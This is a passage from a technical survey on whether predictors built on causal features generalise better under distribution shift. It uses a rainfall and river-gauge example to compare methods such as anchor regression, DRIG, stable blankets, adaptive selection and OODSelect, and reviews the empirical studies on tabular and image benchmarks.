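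Sreekumar and Boddeti then compared methods for different shares of interventional training data. "Resampled" means that training gives interventional and observational examples equal weight. These are the accuracies in predicting A on interventional data:

| Method | 50% interventional | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.9% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| ERM, resampled | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
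| IRM | 78.2% | 78.6% | 76.3% | 71.8% |
| RepLIn | 87.9% | 83.2% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| RepLIn, resampled | 88.5% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 78.4% |

RepLIn with resampling beat every other method tested at each share of interventional data. Without resampling, it fell behind IRM and several others once interventional data made up 5% or less of the training set. Independence therefore helps a lot here, but only if the rare interventional examples are given enough weight in training.

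RepLIn was also tested on photographs of faces and online comments, using features from pretrained networks. The "causal" link in these tests was created by choosing which examples to include. For faces, smiling correlated with gender in the observational data but not in the interventional data. The relative drop in accuracy from observational to interventional data was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller with RepLIn than with resampled ERM. This shows that the penalty works on real images, but not that it works with interventions carried out in the world.

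A synthetic test with five variables suggests that RepLIn needs more than 10% interventional data to help when the causal graph is larger. When half the training data was interventional, RepLIn raised the accuracy for one root cause from 79.7% to 95.4% under an intervention on one of its effects. When 10% was interventional, its accuracy was 72.2%, slightly below the 74.0% for resampled ERM.

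## When should a predictor built on causes do better under a shift?

The main theoretical argument for predicting from causes is that no predictor has a lower worst-case error than the causal one if interventions can change the covariates (the variables available for prediction) in any way but never change the mechanism that generates the target. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proved a version of this result, and *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) extended it to models with hidden variables.

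For the proof, let Y = f(parents) + N, where the noise N has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the parents.

1. The causal predictor f misses Y by exactly N, so its average squared error is σ² under every intervention on the covariates.
2. Let g be any other predictor, using any of the covariates. One possible intervention sets all the covariates at random, independently of N. Then g misses Y by N + (f − g). The two parts are independent, so the error of g is σ² + E[(f − g)²], which is at least σ².
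3. The worst-case error of g is therefore at least σ², which is the worst-case error of f.

Each assumption enters at a particular point:

- **The target's mechanism stays the same.** Otherwise the variance of N could change, and step 1 would fail.
- **The covariates include all the parents.** A missing parent becomes part of N, and its distribution may differ between environments.
- **The noise is additive.** This makes the error of f the same everywhere. If the river is more erratic in wet years, the error of f rises with the rainfall. The conclusion still holds, because g can't beat f when the parents have the same distribution and the other covariates carry no information.
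- **The interventions are arbitrary.** Step 2 needs an intervention that breaks every link between N and the covariates. Christiansen and colleagues show that a single intervention of this kind is enough.

The theorem also takes f as known. If all the training years were dry, the data don't show what happens once the river spills over its banks, and a straight line fitted to those years may predict badly in a flood. Christiansen and colleagues prove that when interventions push the covariates outside their training range, generalisation needs strong assumptions about the shape of f. Training data also can't show that the target's mechanism will stay the same in a new environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they believe nothing useful can be proved without one like it.

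### The running example under shift

In the running example, the causal predictor X1 (rainfall) has a mean squared error of 1, and the all-feature predictor (X1 + X2)/2, which also uses the gauge reading X2, has a mean squared error of 1/2. As long as the gauge measures the river, the all-feature predictor misses Y by (NY − N2)/2. If the variance of the gauge's noise changes from 1 to t, the all-feature predictor's mean squared error becomes 1/4 + t/4, which is lower than the causal predictor's when t is less than 3.

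The outcome is different if something cuts the gauge off from the river and its readings vary at random around zero with variance v. The all-feature predictor then misses Y by NY + (X1 − X2)/2, and its error is 1 + 1/4 + v/4. If the gauge is stuck at zero, so that v = 0, the error is still 5/4 because the predictor puts only half the proper weight on rainfall.

Other shifts can be worked out in the same way:

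| Shift | Error of causal predictor | Error of all-feature predictor | Causal predictor is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall changes in any way | 1 | 1/2 | Never |
| Gauge's noise has variance t | 1 | 1/4 + t/4 | If t > 3 |
| Gauge reads too high by m | 1 | 1/2 + m²/4 | If m > 1.41 |
| Gauge cut off from the river, with variance v | 1 | 5/4 + v/4 | Always |
| River is higher by d for the same rainfall | 1 + d² | 1/2 + d²/4 | Never |

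Both the size of the shift and where it occurs matter. A large change in the weather is no reason to drop the gauge from the predictor, but a change in the river itself is a reason to keep it, because the gauge partly registers that change and the rainfall record doesn't. If unmeasured snowmelt adds 2 units to the river, the causal predictor's error is 5 and the all-feature predictor's is 1.5. The theorem doesn't cover such shifts.

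The same applies to telling cows from camels in pictures. Gu and colleagues imagine two training environments in which the background matches the animal in 95% and 70% of pictures. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the match rate varies between the two environments. That helps if the background is usually misleading in the new environment, but it may reduce accuracy wherever the match rate is above 50%.

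The worst case may be too pessimistic a standard. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors over new environments, in a model where one covariate is an effect of the target and the strength of that effect varies at random. If the strength averages zero, predicting from the causes always has a lower average error than pooling the training data and using every covariate. If it averages something else, predicting from the causes has the lower average error once the strength varies enough. In the running example, suppose the gauge registers c times the river's height, with c averaging 1 across environments. The all-feature predictor's average error is then 1/2 + Var(c)/2, so the causal predictor does better on average only if Var(c) exceeds 1, which would make the gauge very unreliable.

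### Planning for shifts of limited size

If we know the variance of the gauge's noise will never exceed a limit T, we can do better than either predictor. Giving the gauge a weight of 1/(1 + T) and rainfall the rest minimises the worst-case error. For T = 4, the predictor is 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2, and its error is at most 0.8.

The risk is that we set the limit too low. The predictor designed for T still beats the causal one until the noise variance exceeds 2T + 1, which is 9 for T = 4, and does worse beyond that. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor optimal for one class of interventions on the covariates is never worse than the causal predictor in the worst case if the actual interventions belong to that class, but can be worse if they don't.

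We rarely know such a limit. Several methods instead use the differences between training environments as a guide to future shifts, with a parameter that sets how much larger the future shifts might be.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an "anchor", an external variable such as the year or the experimental batch that makes the data differ. If the anchor is a label for the environment, the method chooses the coefficients that minimise

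```
average squared deviation of the residuals
    from their mean in each environment
+ γ · average squared mean residual per environment
```

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. With γ = 0, it ignores differences in the mean between environments. As γ grows, it approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which is the causal one if the environment affects the target only through the covariates and the environments differ enough.

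Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case error over shifts that go in the same directions as those in the training data and are up to √γ times as large. For example, γ = 4 covers shifts up to twice as large.

Suppose the running example has two equally common environments, one in which the gauge reads 1 too high and one in which it reads 1 too low. Anchor regression gives the gauge a weight of 1/(2 + γ):

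| γ | Weight on gauge | Error if gauge is accurate | Error if gauge is off by 1 | Error if gauge is off by 2.24 | Worse than causal predictor beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 3.46 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

With γ = 5, the worst error for shifts up to √5 ≈ 2.24 is 0.86, the lowest that any linear predictor can achieve. However, this choice of γ increases the error when the gauge is accurate.

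An intermediate predictor can also help when all the covariates are causes, if there is hidden confounding. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, X has a causal effect of 1 on Y, and a hidden variable affects both. Pooled least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.66. Under a shift of 1.8 in X, the error is 5.0 with the causal coefficient, 4.7 with pooled least squares and 4.3 with anchor regression (γ = 5). Even someone who knew the true causal effect would predict better with a different coefficient, because X also carries information about the hidden variable.

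Unlike invariant causal prediction (ICP), anchor regression allows the environment to affect the target or a hidden confounder directly. When it does, anchor regression no longer recovers the causal effect, but its guarantee still holds for larger shifts of the same kind. In another example from the anchor regression paper, the shift acted on the hidden confounder, and the causal coefficient did worse than both anchor regression and pooled least squares at every shift size tested.

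### From shifts in the mean to shifts in the noise

Anchor regression only learns from changes in the mean. In environments A (the baseline) and C (a cruder gauge) from earlier, every variable averages zero. The mean residual is therefore zero in both, so the penalty has no effect and the method gives the same answer as pooled least squares for any γ.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, remove this limitation with a method called DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients). It minimises

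```
error in the environment where the error is lowest
+ γ · average over environments of
      (error in that environment − lowest error)
```

Again, γ = 1 gives pooled least squares, and γ = 0 gives least squares on the reference environment, which Shen and colleagues assume has the smallest noise in every direction. Under this assumption, they prove that DRIG has the lowest worst-case error over all noise distributions whose excess over the reference is at most γ times the average excess in training. If the environments differ only in their means, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. With two environments and a very large γ, it approaches causal Dantzig, the earlier method based on differences between environments.

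With training environments A and C, DRIG gives the gauge a weight of 1/(2 + 1.5γ), which is the best choice if the variance of the gauge's noise may rise to 1 + 1.5γ. For γ = 2, this limit is 4, the level in environment C. Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment, gives the same weight. Setting γ = 6 in DRIG raises the limit to 10, but group DRO has no parameter that allows for noise worse than in training.

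Neither method protects against kinds of shift that are absent from training. When trained on A and B, which differ only in how variable the rainfall is, DRIG returns (X1 + X2)/2 for every γ, and a broken gauge would still cause large errors. The data also can't show how large future shifts will be. Shen and colleagues say that without any data from the new environment, the user must choose γ from knowledge of the subject.

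### Keeping the effects that stay stable

Anchor regression and DRIG reduce the weight on an unstable effect. Another option is to keep the stable effects and drop the unstable ones. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, introduced the stable blanket, a set that contains all the target's parents and may also contain other variables from the target's Markov blanket, such as stable effects. They prove that the stable blanket gives the lowest squared error among sets whose relation to the target carries over to new environments.

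If there are no hidden confounders and the target's own mechanism stays the same, we can find the stable blanket from the causal graph. We remove every child of the target whose mechanism shifts, along with all of that child's descendants. We remove a descendant even if its own mechanism is stable, because it can still carry the effects of the shift, just as a logbook that accurately records a faulty gauge's readings also records its errors. Of the remaining variables, we need only those that still help to predict the target.

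Suppose a second gauge measures the river with independent noise of variance 1, and only the first gauge can drift. The stable blanket is rainfall and the second gauge:

| Variables used | Error if the first gauge is off by m |
|---|---|
| Rainfall | 1 |
| Rainfall and second gauge | 1/2 |
| Rainfall and both gauges | 1/3 + m²/9 |

The stable blanket has half the causal predictor's error and is just as safe against drift in the first gauge. But a predictor that uses both gauges does better if the drift is less than about 1.22.

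To use a stable blanket, we need to know which mechanisms will shift. Pfister and colleagues estimate this from several environments using stabilised regression, which fits a model to each subset of the variables and averages the models, giving more weight to those that predict well and vary little between environments. As with ICP, an effect that was stable in training may still shift later.

*Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers the case where some variables keep their mechanisms while the mechanisms of the others change arbitrarily. It shows that a predictor using only some of the stable variables can do better in the worst case than one using all of them.

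### Working out which shift has happened

We often have some data from the new environment, at least on the covariates. Zuo and Wang use such data to choose which covariates to predict from. Their method uses many training environments to learn a rule that links summaries of the covariates, such as variances and correlations, to the subset of covariates that predicts best.

In the running example, X2 − X1 equals NY + N2 and normally has variance 2. If the gauge's noise is the only thing that can change, we should drop the gauge once this variance exceeds 4. We can estimate the variance without measuring the river.

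The river's own noise may also change. If its variance rises to 4, perhaps because of unmeasured snowmelt, X2 − X1 has variance 5, as it would if the gauge's noise rose to 4 instead. The covariates have the same distribution in both cases, and the all-feature predictor has an error of 1.25 in both. But the causal predictor has an error of 4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is the better choice only in the second. Zuo and Wang show that no summary of the covariates is enough when a shift in a hidden parent and a shift in its proxy look alike but favour different sets. Choosing between the predictors then requires measurements of the target.

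### A few labelled examples from the new environment

Such measurements may be scarce. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting the heart rates of intensive-care patients 48 hours after admission. A hospital new to the system has data on many arriving patients but knows the outcome for only a few.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies when causal knowledge helps in linear regression with plenty of data from the old environments and n labelled examples from the new one. Causal knowledge supplies candidate sets of variables, such as the parents, the stable blanket and the full set. Each set gives a predictor trained on the old data.

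The result depends on the margin Δ, the difference in error between the best candidate and another one in the new environment. With two candidates, about 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to match the better one, and this number grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may take about 1/Δ². Ignoring constant factors, if the margin is 0.1, 10 examples are enough, whereas picking by lowest error may take 100.

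Their procedure splits the labelled examples into two halves:

1. On the first half, it trains a new predictor from scratch and keeps only the candidates whose predictions are close to those of the new predictor. If none are, it returns the new predictor. This prevents misleading old data from making the result much worse than starting afresh.
2. On the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, drops those whose predictions are far from the average, and repeats until the list stops changing.

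The guarantee requires enough old data, a best candidate close to the best possible linear predictor, and a minimum number of new examples that grows slightly faster than d, the number of variables. That minimum doesn't depend on how accurate the prediction has to be, whereas training from scratch takes about d/ε examples to get within ε of the lowest possible error.

Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If n is below some constant divided by Δ, any rule that picks one of two candidates will, in some cases, have a fixed chance of picking the worse one. Blending the candidates doesn't avoid the problem, since with n this small any method can have an error at least Δ/8 above the lowest possible. Unlimited old data would not help. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the candidates differ a lot, which in linear models happens when the shift is large.

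Their worked example resembles the one with two gauges, except that the target has two causes. Predicting from the parents gives an error of 1, from the stable blanket 1/2, and from the full set 1/3 + m²/9, where m is the size of the shift. The full set's error is about 0.17 lower than the stable blanket's with no shift, equal to it at m = 1.22 and 2.6 higher at m = 5. Near m = 1.22 it is very hard to tell which of the two is better, but a wrong choice adds little error.

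The example also shows why keeping all the invariant sets can be better than taking their intersection, as ICP does. Suppose the old environments differ only in the first cause. ICP then returns that cause alone, and its predictions fail when the second cause shifts. The stable blanket is still among the sets that passed the test, so a few labelled examples can be enough to identify it. In simulations with moderate shifts, four examples were too few to eliminate the bad candidates, and eight were much better. With large shifts, four were enough even when the candidates included every subset of the four variables.

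Kostin and colleagues then tested the procedure on the light tunnel described earlier, a physical device with known causes. They trained on three environments and predicted a light sensor's readings under a new intervention that caused a strong shift. The predictor trained on the pooled training data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then ICP. Their procedure had a low error with only a few labelled examples, and it also beat simple selection when there were more.

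A second test involved predicting brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel, using features from a pretrained network. Ordinary training, group DRO and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) produced nearly identical predictors, all with high errors. Simple selection sometimes did worse than training on the new examples alone, but the paper's procedure avoided this. The results are averages of only five runs.

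Both tests use a device built to have clean interventions. On gene activity data with ten genes, ICP rejected every set of variables, probably because of hidden confounders. Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 subsets as candidates, so causal knowledge didn't shorten the list.

Even complete causal knowledge may not narrow down which variables to use as predictors. One can construct a linear model in which we know the whole graph and which mechanisms can shift, but any of the 2^d subsets of the d variables could be the best, depending on the sizes of the shifts.

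## Do causal predictors generalise better on real data?

In the running example, the predictor that uses only rainfall (X1) beats the one that also uses the gauge reading (X2) if the gauge breaks or becomes much noisier, but it does worse under most other shifts. We need real data to tell how often shifts of the first kind occur, and most large comparisons so far have favoured ordinary training on every available variable.

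The best-known comparison for images is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-authored the paper on invariant risk minimisation (IRM) a year earlier. They built DomainBed, a testbed of seven data sets that each contain several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Earlier papers had used different networks and different rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under the same conditions and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the best results on all seven data sets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) concludes that inconsistent evaluation accounted for most of the gains in earlier papers.

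One inconsistency was in how researchers chose settings such as penalty strength. Choosing them by accuracy in the test environment, as in the original Colored MNIST experiment, uses information about that environment that should be held back. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Distribution shift remains an unsolved problem despite ERM's good results. WILDS is a later collection of ten real-world data sets, including satellite images and tissue slides. Accuracy on these data sets still drops substantially in new environments, even for methods that do well on synthetic tests.

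DomainBed also does not settle whether causal predictors generalise better, because a method may fail to find the causes in the pixels. We need data in which people can say which variables are causes to test the causes themselves.

### Sixteen prediction tasks about people

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables with named columns, such as age and education. Their 16 classification tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted the features into groups:

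- **Causal:** the feature almost certainly affects the target, and it is hard to argue that the target affects the feature.
- **Arguably causal:** all the causal features, plus those that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- **Anti-causal:** the target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

In one task, the target is whether someone has a diagnosis of diabetes, and the environments are groups of people of different races. Nastl and Hardt sorted most of the 25 features as follows:

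| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal, in addition to these | Obesity, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health, use of health care |
| Anti-causal | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, coronary heart disease, heart attack or stroke, health insurance |

Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but it is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get insured.

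Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, including decision-tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned and selected the models using only data from the training environments.

On all 16 tasks, models using every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training environments and the new ones, up to error bars. Models using the arguably causal features also had higher accuracy than those using the causal features in both kinds of environment, again up to error bars. When the environment changed, the all-feature models lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models on seven tasks. The causal models had the smaller loss on only one task, predicting death in hospital, and only because the model predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

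Models with causal features essentially predicted the majority outcome on seven of the 16 tasks. This is unsurprising for features as broad as sex and education, which rarely raise the probability of a disease above 50%. The loss of accuracy under distribution shift is therefore a poor measure of these models' robustness, because a model that always predicts the majority outcome loses accuracy only if that outcome becomes less common.

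**Adding the target's effects** to the causal or arguably causal features also improved out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on all five tasks that had such anti-causal features. Used alone, the anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and on two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones.

The way accuracy works may explain this result, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding. A feature that doesn't improve accuracy on its own can improve it in combination with others. Suppose 15% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds. Someone with high blood pressure then has a 35% chance of diabetes, so the best guess is still "no". But if other features have already raised the chance to 30%, high blood pressure raises it to 56% and changes the best guess to "yes".

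Methods designed to find causes or invariance did not help. On the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned causes on only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm on only four of 14. PC listed the number of weeks someone had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

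Some of the labels are probably wrong, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 460,000 models to see whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. A subset clearly beat the full set only on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a pupil answers a question correctly. All the better subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill is surely a cause of whether the answer is right, so even this exception doesn't favour causal predictors. Leaving it out may help because the same skill is harder for pupils in some environments than in others.

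These results are consistent with the worst-case theorem from the previous section, because the theorem assumes that the predictor uses all the target's parents. Nastl and Hardt labelled only five of the 7,491 features in the task of predicting death in hospital as causal, so they almost certainly left out some parents. The arguably causal sets probably also contain some effects of the target. The study therefore tests the best approximation to a causal predictor that informed people could build, which is also what people would have to use in practice.

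The theorem also allows any shift in the covariates, but real environments may differ in milder ways. Nastl and Hardt point out that if environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best predictor in one can also be the best in the others. Similarly, a change in the weather in the running example is never a reason to ignore the gauge.

The mechanism that produces the target from its causes may also change. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. A predictor built on causes is no better protected from this kind of change than other predictors.

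### Hidden confounders that differ between environments

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of ERM and all-feature predictors to hidden confounders. For example, economic policy differs between states and may affect both a household's income and whether it receives food stamps. An earlier section showed that a shift in a hidden confounder can change the relation between a target and its observed causes, even if the target's mechanism stays the same.

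An unrecorded cause can even reverse the sign of a regression coefficient. Suppose one valley averages 1 unit of rain and 8 units of unrecorded snowmelt, while another averages 5 units of rain and no snowmelt. In both valleys, an extra unit of rain raises the river by one unit, but the river in the rainier valley is 4 units lower on average. If rainfall has variance 1 within each valley, a regression on the pooled data gives rainfall a coefficient of −0.6.

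Reddy and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal in a simulation. IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO got the sign wrong, as ERM did. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of the covariate, restored the correct sign, and adding a covariate that directly reflected the confounder reduced the error further. Adding average rainfall also works for the two valleys, because it identifies the valley. In a third valley, it helps only if snowmelt is related to average rainfall in the same way.

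The evidence that this happens in real data is weaker. Reddy and colleagues measured shifts in eight of the data sets from the earlier study and found changes in the distributions of the covariates, the target, the covariates given the target, and the target given the covariates. They take this combination as a sign of hidden confounding, but all four distributions can also change without a hidden confounder, for example if one state has poorer households and also changes its rules for food stamps.

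The mutual information measurements also have a problem. For diabetes, the reported shift in the target given the covariates is 2.13, but a yes-or-no target can carry at most one bit of information. The four measures are linked by an identity, and the other three imply a value of only about 0.06. The largest measured shifts are therefore unreliable. Reddy and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest confounders, which gives hypotheses to check but no evidence that the confounders exist.

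Their accuracy figures are more informative. They used the same feature groups and averaged OOD accuracy over the data sets and over several random settings of each method:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
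| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method improved when it received the arguably causal features as well as the causal ones. The remaining features added little for XGBoost and slightly reduced accuracy for three of the other methods. This suggests that much of the advantage of using all features over only the causal ones comes from variables that plausibly include missing causes, rather than from clear effects of the target. Since these models were not tuned, the comparison doesn't overturn Nastl and Hardt's result that all features do best.

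Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each environment instead of relying only on invariant ones. In their proof for the case where the covariates cause the target, they assume that the target is less informative about the environment once we know the covariates, which can be false. Suppose a warm spring brings a lot of snowmelt and slightly more rain. The river's height is then better evidence of whether the spring was warm if we know how much it rained. The advice may still be good where confounding is strong, but the theorem does not establish it in general.

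### Proxies for causes that nobody recorded

A proxy is an observed variable that carries information about an unobserved cause. It can be a spurious correlate of the target and still make up for part of what a causal predictor is missing. Zuo and Wang illustrate this with a hidden cause H, an observed cause C and a proxy P:

```
Y ← H + C + NY
P ← H − C + NP
```

H, C and both noise terms are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. Without any shift, the best prediction from C alone is C, and the best prediction from both variables is 1.5·C + 0.5·P. If we fix these predictors and then change the environment, their squared errors are:

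| Shift | Error using C | Error using C and P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of H rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to C | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 4 added to P | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps most when the hidden cause shifts, because it partly reflects that shift. It does harm only if its own noise increases by more than 2. Zuo and Wang found the same pattern in simulations that trained the predictors on a mixture of shifted environments.

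If some causes are missing from the data, we would expect predictors that use all features to do well as long as the proxies for those causes remain reliable. This could explain the results on tabular data, where high blood pressure, for example, might be a proxy for unrecorded risk factors for diabetes. But nobody has shown which features act as proxies in those data sets.

Zuo and Wang's adaptive method, introduced in the previous section, is designed to use proxies only where they work. It fits one predictor for each candidate subset on all the training data and trains a selector, such as a decision tree, to choose when to use each one. The selector's training accounts for the size of the errors, so the choice between two subsets with nearly equal errors matters little.

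They compared this with a contextual predictor, which uses the same kind of summary to adjust every coefficient instead of only choosing among subsets. The two real tests had quite different environments. In one, the task was to predict bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables, with each of 730 days as an environment. In the other, it was to predict the logarithm of income from census data with 590 columns. The environments were the US states and Puerto Rico, and because there were too many subsets to try, the method learned a weight for each column instead. These are the mean squared errors in held-out environments:

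| Method | Bike rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all covariates | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Lasso | 35.09 | 0.6168 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | Not run |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adaptive selection had about 4% less error than least squares for bike rentals but only 0.4% less for income. The gain for income is small compared with the differences between groups of held-out states. ICP returned no variables for bike rentals, so it could only predict the average. We would expect this if unmeasured causes changed from day to day.

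The tests show that adapting to the covariates in a new environment can beat any single fixed predictor, including one restricted to an invariant set. Neither test shows that proxies produced the gains. All four weather variables plausibly affect how many people rent bikes, and the method doesn't need to know which variables are causes.

The contextual predictor did slightly better in both tests, but its flexibility can lead to large errors. When Zuo and Wang replaced its learned summary of the census data with a fixed one, its error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.78 for least squares and 0.89 for adaptive selection. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the predictor extrapolated its coefficients. In simulations, the contextual predictor also did worse when there were five or more irrelevant covariates, or when the shifts in training were much weaker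 than those in the test.

Adaptive selection requires the proxy to fail in some of the training environments. If the proxy worked in all of them, no selector could learn from the data when to ignore it.

### Benchmarks whose shifts do little harm

ERM may do well because the tests rarely break the correlations it relies on. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue this about the leading OOD data sets. On many of them, models that are more accurate in the training distribution are also more accurate outside it, a pattern called accuracy on the line. We would expect the opposite if the more accurate models owed their advantage to correlations that later failed.

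The running example can produce either pattern. Consider predictors that give the gauge a weight of w and the rainfall a weight of 1 − w. Suppose the gauge works at 90% of new sites, while at the other 10% it gives random readings with the same spread as before:

| Weight on gauge | Training error | New sites, working gauge | New sites, broken gauge | All new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
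| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.65 |

At sites with a working gauge, predictors with lower training error also have lower test error, so they are "on the line". The order is reversed at sites with a broken gauge, where predictors with lower training error have higher test error. Across all new sites, the predictor that relies most on the gauge again has the lowest average error.

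A benchmark can therefore test for harmful reliance on non-causal correlates only if enough of those correlates become unreliable under the shift. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.), gives one condition for this, which is that the non-causal correlations reverse or become much noisier outside the training distribution. It shows that benchmarks with such a reversal do not have strong "accuracy on the line" (a correlation across models between accuracy inside and outside the training distribution).

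Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading benchmarks in 2025 and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, where models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate under shift. They call these benchmarks misspecified, meaning that the benchmarks do not test what they are supposed to. They recommend looking for natural interventions, which are unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that change the correlations.

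Colored MNIST, a benchmark where the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test environment, does meet the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows that standard methods do badly in the reversed environment. Adding another environment with the usual correlation doesn't solve the problem, but adding one where the correlation is also reversed brings accuracy in the worst environment much closer to the median.

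A medical example shows why such a test matters. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis, so the tube is an effect of the target. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. It will still score well if the test images come from hospitals that also take X-rays after treatment.

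However, accuracy on the line is not always a fault in a benchmark. If the data sets are representative of the shifts that occur in deployment, the pattern means that harmful shifts are uncommon and ERM is a sensible default. Choosing only benchmarks where the pattern fails would show which methods cope with harmful shifts, but not how often such shifts occur. For diagnosis, knowing which methods cope may matter more, because even a rare failure can do serious harm.

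### Failures hidden by the average

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line, where models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate out of distribution, and still contain many examples for which this pattern reverses. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding these examples.

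Salaudeen and colleagues first train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which out-of-distribution (OOD) examples each model classifies correctly. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in the training distribution. To make the search practical, OODSelect allows examples to be partly included and adjusts the proportions by gradient descent. They measure the final correlation on models not used in the search.

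The table shows the largest subset they found for each data set with a correlation below −0.3:

| Data set | OOD examples | Size of subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| VLCS, objects in four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
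| Terra Incognita, camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS, objects in four artistic styles | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full OOD set and −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. The share of patients with no finding was almost the same in both, so OODSelect hadn't just picked out one of the two classes. However, a larger share of patients in the subset had certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared pictures, while those left out looked more like the training data.

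A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full set. On the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was near zero, which suggests that OODSelect finds something other than difficult images. The effect changed in strength but remained when the search and the test used models from different families of networks.

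Wrong labels are another possible cause of negative correlations. If someone labels a cat as a dog, a better model is more likely to predict "cat" and be marked wrong. The near-zero correlation for the hardest examples is some evidence against this explanation, and mislabelling seems unlikely to explain 77% of a data set. It may be a bigger concern for a small subset, such as the one in PACS.

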